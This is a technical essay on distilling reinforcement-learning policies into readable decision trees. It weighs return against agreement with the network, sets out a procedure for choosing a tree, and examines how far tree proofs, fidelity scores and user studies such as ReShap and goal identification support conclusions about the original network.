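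Counting the operations needed for one decision can rank policies differently from counting the operations in the whole policy. LunarLander has eight inputs and four actions, so a linear policy requires 32 multiplications for each decision. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves requires ten comparisons for each decision but contains 1,023 in total. The tree is therefore easier to follow than the linear policy for a single decision, but much harder to read in full.

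Kohler and colleagues compared linear policies, neural networks, ordinary trees and oblique trees, which test weighted sums of several inputs. No type of policy had the best trade-off between return and readability on every task. A small neural network did best on LunarLander and a tree on Pong. These results depend on the assumption that short, fast programs are readable. A neural network with few weights is a short program, but a person may still not know what the weights mean.

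### What distillation may give up

A distilled tree with few leaves may use them poorly because it has to follow its reference policy. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) compared VIPER, which imitated an optimal policy, with their program OMDT. OMDT uses no reference policy and searches the trees up to a given size for the one with the highest expected return. Both methods were limited to eight leaves and two hours of computing on each of 13 tasks.

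OMDT's trees had the higher return on eight tasks, the same on three and a lower one on two. Here are five of the tasks, with returns rescaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one 1:

| Task | States | VIPER | OMDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Three-dimensional navigation | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
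| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

In the frozen lake task, a player crosses slippery ice and must avoid holes. Under the optimal policy, the player often passes through the right-hand side of the lake. VIPER's tree had leaves that copied the optimal actions there, but a player following the tree fell into holes on the left and never reached that side. OMDT's tree used its leaves for places the player visited when following it.

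The XOR result has a different explanation. The correct action depends on a combination of two inputs, so the first question alone barely helps, and a program such as CART that chooses one question at a time does badly. Every wrong action loses reward, so OMDT's tree must agree with the optimal policy almost everywhere to score 1.00. A better way of fitting the tree to imitate that policy would therefore have raised both agreement and reward.

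OMDT's main weakness, as tic-tac-toe shows, is that its search slows down quickly as the number of states grows. It also needs the probability of every possible transition, while distillation needs only a simulator. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) breaks the search into smaller steps. On a task with 4,093 states, it started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes and raised the score to 0.64 within an hour, while OMDT alone reached 0.05 in an hour. But on the paper's largest task, with 7,958 states, both methods scored close to 0.

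Reinforcement learning can also train a tree directly, using only a simulator. In *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021), the program can query the state before it acts, at a small penalty per query, and the queries it learns to make form the tree.

One test of the method used a 50-unit road with three lanes. The first lane is safe but earns 10% less, while the other two contain potholes that each subtract five points. A tree needs many questions to avoid every pothole. With limited depth, the trees trained directly stayed in the safe lane wherever they couldn't avoid the potholes. VIPER's trees kept imitating the expert's swerves, hit potholes and earned less. A single-leaf tree that always chooses the safe lane would earn 45 of the possible 50 points, but it would never agree with an expert that dodges every pothole by switching between the other two lanes.

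Some methods lose reward when they convert a trained soft tree into one with ordinary yes-or-no questions. Van Puyvelde and colleagues convert the tree by keeping only the input with the largest weight at each node, so the tree people read isn't quite the one that was trained. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduced SYMPOL, which avoids this loss by training the yes-or-no tree directly. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), SYMPOL was consistently among the best interpretable methods and earned significantly more reward than other tree methods on several control tasks.

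A directly trained tree is a useful benchmark for a distilled one, although it wasn't trained to imitate the black-box network and so can't explain it. If a directly trained tree with 16 leaves earns 220 points and a distilled tree of the same size earns 180, the distilled tree's low return isn't due to its size alone.

### Why a combined score is misleading

The FIPE paper also averages the two measures into a single score:

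combined score = (normalised reward + agreement) ÷ 2.

A policy with a normalised reward of 0.9 and an agreement of 0.6 gets the same score, 0.75, as a policy with a reward of 0.6 and an agreement of 0.9. However, the first might be a good replacement for the network but a poor explanation of it, and the second might be the reverse.

The ranking can also change with how the rewards are normalised. Suppose we score each policy by averaging its normalised reward and its agreement. One policy has a reward of 18 and 90% agreement, and another has a reward of 20 and 75% agreement. If we divide the rewards by 20, the first policy scores higher, at 0.90 against 0.875. If a random policy earns 15 and we rescale the rewards so that 15 becomes 0 and 20 becomes 1, the second scores higher, at 0.875 against 0.75.

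Giving the two measures different weights doesn't solve the problem. Neither of the policies with 0.9 and 0.6 would dominate a third policy that scored 0.7 on both measures, and this third policy would be the only one to reach 0.65 on both. But no choice of weights would rank it first, because one of the other two always has a weighted average of at least 0.75. FIPE's objective is also a weighted sum, so it has the same limitation.

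### A selection procedure

It is safer to keep the measures separate until the purpose decides between them:

1. Set a minimum for the measure that the purpose requires, which is return for a replacement and agreement for an explanation.
2. Build candidates of many sizes, and include a directly trained tree if the aim is a replacement.
3. Measure each candidate's size, return and agreement, and plot them all.
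4. Discard the dominated candidates.
5. Discard those below the minimum.
6. From the rest, choose the smallest, or the best on the other measure if they are all small enough to read.
7. Test the chosen policy again on new episodes.

Here are five invented candidates for a network with a return of 200:

| Invented candidate | Leaves | Return | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 150 | 70% |
| B | 16 | 195 | 78% |
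| C | 32 | 185 | 90% |
| D | 64 | 180 | 88% |
| E | 256 | 198 | 97% |

C dominates D because it is smaller and has a higher return and higher agreement. Even if the differences in return and agreement were due to chance, D would have twice as many leaves and no demonstrated advantage. None of the other candidates dominates another.

If the tree will replace the network and must earn at least 190 points, only B and E qualify, and B is much easier to read. If the tree will explain the network and must agree with it in at least 85% of states, only C and E qualify, and C is the natural choice. The combined score, with returns divided by 200, ignores size and would therefore select E for both purposes. It would also rank D (0.89) above B (0.88), although D meets neither requirement and B is the best replacement.

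When choosing a policy to explain the network, one should not favor a candidate for getting a higher return than the network, although the extra return would make it a better replacement. Such candidates should be compared by size and agreement only, or with the return replaced by the absolute difference between the candidate's return and the network's.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* describes a similar choice for a pole-balancing tree. The paper limits the tree to seven levels to keep it readable. It monitors agreement during distillation, but its main criterion, a sensible one for a controller, is whether the tree can balance the pole for 1,000 steps in each of 50 consecutive test episodes.

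Sometimes no readable candidate meets the minimum. If the explanation had to reach 95% agreement, only E would pass, and few people would read a tree with its 256 leaves. One could then explain the network's behaviour in a smaller set of states, such as those where it brakes, because a small tree might reach 95% there. Lowering the minimum to 90% after seeing the results would let C pass, but it would still misdescribe one in ten of the network's decisions.

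## What a fidelity score allows one to conclude about the reference policy

A high agreement score between a tree and its network supports conclusions about the network less than one might expect. People will still want to draw them from the tree. They may prove that the tree never crashes and assume the same of the network, or read the tree to predict what the network will do.

### Proofs about trees

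Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER to produce trees that a computer can check. A tree divides the states into regions and follows one simple rule in each, so a program can search all of them for a violation. They checked four trees:

| Task | Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Pong, 31 nodes | The paddle never misses the ball | Proved after a repair | Under 5 seconds |
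| Cart-pole, moving right | The pole stays up for the first ten steps | Proved for a linear approximation of the physics | 1.5 seconds |
| Cart-pole, balancing, 3 nodes | The system returns to rest after a small disturbance | Proved for a polynomial approximation of the physics | 3.9 seconds |
| Atari Pong, 769 nodes | Small changes in the input don't change the action | Safe size of change computed at five states | Under 3 seconds per state |

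Checking a neural network took much longer. For the last property, a specialised program took 12 to 649 seconds at four of the five states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

In simplified Pong, the network and the tree both scored perfectly over 50 test episodes. The checking program still found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. The network did not have this fault. Bastani and colleagues corrected it by adding a question to the top of the tree, and the program then proved that the tree never loses. They point out that the network may have other faults that they cannot know about.

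In the balancing task, the original network and its tree both earned the maximum return, but neither was stable. A policy can earn that return by keeping the pole up, even if the pole never comes to rest. The researchers therefore distilled a new tree from a different reference policy, a controller calculated from the equations of motion. They proved that this new tree is stable, but the original network is not.

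Bewley is therefore right to object that a proof about the tree need not hold for the network, although Bastani and colleagues claim the proven properties only for their trees. The usual reply, which Bewley also accepts, is to put the tree in control and discard the network. The proof then covers the policy in use, as far as the model of the physics is accurate. Using the tree may lower the return a little. On HalfCheetah, VIPER's tree had a return of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. With 9,757 nodes, the tree was also hardly readable.

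### Trees for a team of drones

Farooq and Iqbal want their networks to keep controlling the drones, so they need the results to apply to those networks. Teams of three, five or seven simulated drones move on a 20 × 20 grid and have up to 200 steps to capture three fixed targets. Each drone sees only its immediate surroundings and can send its neighbours one of 128 messages.

The researchers distilled each drone's network into a tree. Agreement was only 78.2% with the raw observations as inputs, but rose to 97.9% with 50 prepared features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received. These trees have 15 levels. Allowing 20 levels more than doubled the number of leaves, to about 4,200, but raised agreement only to 98.3%.

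They then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events. For the five-drone team, the model met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety. To find out whether the networks behaved similarly, the researchers ran them for 10,000 episodes and compared six of the properties:

| Property | Requirement | Model built from the trees | Networks |
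|---|---|---|---|
| Drones collide | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep their distance | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The team captures at least one target | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| The team captures all targets in time | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Drones coordinate a capture | At least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

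The networks did better than the model on all six. The differences are probably real, because they are larger than the stated margins of sampling error, though only just for collisions. The model's errors were on the cautious side here, but the method does not guarantee that.

The model also differs from the trees in that it sometimes replaces a tree's action with a random one and represents the other drones by statistics from 1,000 recorded episodes. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that their results are not strict bounds. One of their safety margins contains an arithmetic mistake. For seven drones, they calculate a collision risk of at most 0.41% and say that up to 1.68 percentage points of additional error would still leave the total below 1%, but the total could reach 2.09%.

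Simulating the networks provides the best evidence about them. Their estimated collision risk is 0.2%, give or take 0.09 percentage points, and this estimate doesn't depend on the trees.

### How much of a proof carries over

An agreement score does give some guarantee. Given the same random events, two deterministic policies behave identically until they first disagree, so the network can violate a property that the tree satisfies only in an episode with a disagreement. As before, the chance of such an episode is at most Te, where e is the disagreement rate on the network's states. Therefore,

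network's chance of a violation ≤ tree's chance of a violation + Te.

For a tree that provably never violates the property, the guarantee over 100 steps is as follows:

| Agreement | Network's chance of a violation |
|---|---|
| 99% | At most 100%, so no guarantee |
| 99.9% | At most 10% |
| 99.99% | At most 1% |

Farooq and Iqbal state the same bound and call it vacuous for their drones, because 200 steps with 2.1% disagreement give a limit of 420%. The bound is even looser for a whole team, since a disagreement by any one drone can affect the others.

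One proposed reason the safety results nevertheless matched well is that only 7% of the disagreements occurred when drones were close enough to risk colliding, while 68% occurred in crowded areas, where the drones exchange many messages. This is plausible, but it can't replace the bound, because a different turn in open space may be harmless at the time and still put two drones on a collision course.

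The bound covers only events within an episode of limited length, so it doesn't cover stability, which concerns behavior over unlimited time. It also doesn't cover the robustness of the Pong tree, which depends on states close to the visited ones, where the policies may disagree even if they always agree on the recordings.

### Counting episodes without disagreement

A better test is to count the episodes in which the policies disagree at all. Suppose this happens in a share q of the network's episodes. The chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent episodes is

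(1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 1%, this chance falls below 5% at n = 299. So after about 300 episodes without a disagreement, we can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1% of episodes contain one. The network's chance of a violation is then at most one percentage point above the tree's. Other limits require approximately n = 3 ÷ q episodes, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000.

If one episode contains a disagreement, the same 1% limit requires 473 episodes in total. The evaluator has to choose the number of episodes in advance, because continuing until the result looks good would invalidate the calculation. Counting episodes avoids assuming that errors in consecutive states are independent.

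Few readable trees would pass. Farooq and Iqbal's trees, for example, differ from their networks about twice per episode. Letting the tree overrule the network whenever they differ would be the same as deploying the tree, because the system would always take the tree's action.

For a single property, it is also easier to test the network directly. If the network completes 300 episodes without a collision, its collision risk is at most 1% with the same confidence. The tree is more useful for checking many properties, including some that people may think of later, because one set of episodes without disagreement covers them all. It can also suggest where to look for faults in the network. When a program finds a state in which the tree fails, one can start the network there and see what it does, as in simplified Pong.

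### Predicting the network by reading the tree

People who read a tree to understand a network face two sources of error: they may misread the tree, and the tree may differ from the network. Let h be the share of states in which people correctly predict the tree's action, and f the share in which the tree agrees with the network, both measured on the same states. The share in which they correctly predict the network's action is then between

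h + f − 1 and 1 − |h − f|.

The lower limit holds because a prediction can be wrong only if misreading or disagreement occurs. Misreading occurs in a share 1 − h of states and disagreement in a share 1 − f, so together they affect at most a share (1 − h) + (1 − f) of states.

The upper limit comes from the states with exactly one error. Someone who reads the tree correctly where it differs from the network will name the wrong action, and so will someone who misreads the tree where it matches the network. A prediction can therefore be right only where neither error occurs or both do. The two errors occur in shares 1 − h and 1 − f of the states, so at least |h − f| of the states have exactly one.

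Suppose people work out a tree's action correctly in 90 of 100 states, and the tree agrees with the network in 80. They then predict the network's action correctly in 70 to 90 states. The number is 70 if all ten mistakes fall where the policies agree, and 90 if all ten fall where the policies disagree and people happen to name the network's action each time.

Two errors always cancel out when there are only two actions, because there is only one other action to name, but they would cancel out much less often with nine actions, as in MsPacman. If they never cancelled out, people could be right in at most 80 of the 100 states.

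Someone who predicts the network's action by following the tree without error will be right as often as the tree agrees with the network. For the RoadRunner tree in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, that would be 54.7% of states.

A larger tree can make predictions worse even though it agrees with the network more often. In this invented example, the smaller tree is the better explanation:

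| Invented tree | People read it correctly | Agreement with the network | People predict the network correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 leaves | 95% | 80% | 75% to 85% |
| 500 leaves | 70% | 97% | 67% to 73% |

A deep tree can be so large that it is harder to read than a compact neural network, according to an argument by Lipton that Kohler and colleagues cite. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors of their large trees read only parts with 8 to 15 nodes, extracted by tracing the paths to leaves where collisions are likely. Auditors should read these parts more accurately, but the agreement score would have to be computed from the states that reach them.

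### Which policy ReShap's participants predicted

Qian and colleagues tested ReShap on 50 people. Each participant saw a decision tree for MsPacman and answered four questions, each about which action the tree would take given the values of three features. The researchers recorded the answers and response times, then asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

The study counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree's action. It therefore measures h, how well people can read the tree, and not how well they can predict the network. Combining h with the agreement score would give only a range for people's accuracy in predicting the network, and both would have to be measured on the same states.

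Four states are also too few to estimate h. Even if the states were a random sample and everyone answered all four correctly, people could still misread the tree in up to 53% of states, according to the formula for episodes.

It is also unclear which tree the participants read. The questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, and according to the paper they are based on its printed tree. But that tree first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, and the questions give no value for feature 13. The questions fit the tree in the 2025 preprint much better, since it tests features 12, 4 and 2 against thresholds of about 14,173, 2,305 and 6,695. In that tree, the second question leads to action 7. The preprint describes a study of the same design with 30 participants who had training in reinforcement learning. If the 50 participants saw the preprint's tree, their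 answers don't show how readable the paper's tree is.

Reading such a tree correctly may require little understanding. The 16 features are numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, and the researchers acknowledge that these numbers have no clear meaning. A participant can compare 6,893 with 14,173 and reach the right leaf without knowing whether a ghost is nearby. LunarLander would be a better test, because its features are quantities such as speed and angle.

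A small change would make the study informative about the network. The researchers could draw states at random from the network's episodes and score every answer twice, once against the tree's action and once against the network's. A second group that answers without seeing the tree would show how much of the success comes from guessing common actions.

### Identifying the network's goal

People who can predict a policy's single actions may still not know what goal it was trained for. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four networks to play Ms. Pacman, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. They then showed 100 people explanations of a network's decision in a particular situation and asked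 which of the four goals the network was trained for.

Everyone answered four questions for each of four types of explanation. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct goal | Average rating of own understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the network in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
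| Map of the parts of the screen that most influenced the action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The sentence about the next action is completely faithful, since it states what the network is about to do. People who read it still did little better than the 25% expected by chance, and with 400 answers the difference could easily be luck. Moving left, for example, might be a way to eat a dot or to escape a ghost. The two explanation types that cover future events did better, although the reward forecast helped mainly with the goal of losing a life, the only goal with negative rewards.

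A whole tree contains far more information than one action, so people might identify goals better with a tree. Towers and colleagues didn't test trees, but one could apply their method by distilling each of the four networks into a tree and asking people to match the trees to the goals. Unlike ReShap's questions, this would test a conclusion about the network, because the correct answer is the goal used to train it. However, the goal only approximately describes what the network does, since these networks sometimes played badly.

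Participants judged their own understanding poorly. They rated the sentence almost as highly as the video, although the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers. When they were "very confident" about an answer based on the sentence, they were right only 20.8% of the time. Trust ratings, such as those in the ReShap study, are therefore weak evidence that people understand a policy.

### Same actions for different reasons

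Even complete agreement on recorded states doesn't show that a tree and a network respond to the same things. Suppose a network brakes whenever the brake lights of the car in front are on, while a tree brakes whenever the gap to that car is short. If the lights are on in exactly those recorded states where the gap is short, agreement is 100%. But when the gap is short and the car in front has broken brake lights, the tree brakes and the network does not. Someone who had read the tree would wrongly expect the network to brake, in a situation where failing to brake could cause a collision.

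One way to look for such differences is to compare the two policies' feature attributions, which measure how much each input contributed to a decision. A similar comparison revealed such a difference between Dmitruka and Freivalds' power-grid network and its tree.

But attributions can miss the difference. Qian and colleagues use Shapley values. An input's Shapley value is the change in the expected action when that input is revealed, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the inputs one at a time. When only some inputs are known, their formula computes the expected action by averaging over visited states that share those inputs.

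Suppose the network and the tree both brake in 10% of states. Learning that the lights are on raises the chance of braking from 10% to 100%, and so does learning that the gap is short, because the two always occur together. Whichever input we learn first gets all 90 points of credit, so each gets 45 on average over the two orders. Both policies get these same attributions, although one uses only the lights and the other only the gap. In general, this formula gives identical attributions to any two policies that agree in every visited state.

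Changing the lights and the gap independently would reveal the difference, because the network's braking would change only with the lights and the tree's only with the gap. However, this can produce combinations of inputs that never occur, and a network's response to those may be arbitrary. Qian and colleagues chose their formula to avoid this problem.

Another weakness is that the version for deterministic policies averages the numbers that label the actions, so renumbering the actions would change the attributions even though the policy stayed the same. Using the probability of each action avoids this.

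Comparing two policies' inputs and outputs cannot show that they work the same way internally. A network might estimate the time until a collision, while a tree that takes the same action in every possible state compares distances and speeds separately. Telling them apart would require examining the network's internal calculations, but this difference does not matter for predicting what the network will do. A difference does matter if one policy responds to brake lights and the other to the gap to the car ahead, because their actions can then differ. The most direct test for this is to simulate realistic situations in which these clues no longer occur together, such as a car braking with broken brake lights, and compare the two policies' actions there.
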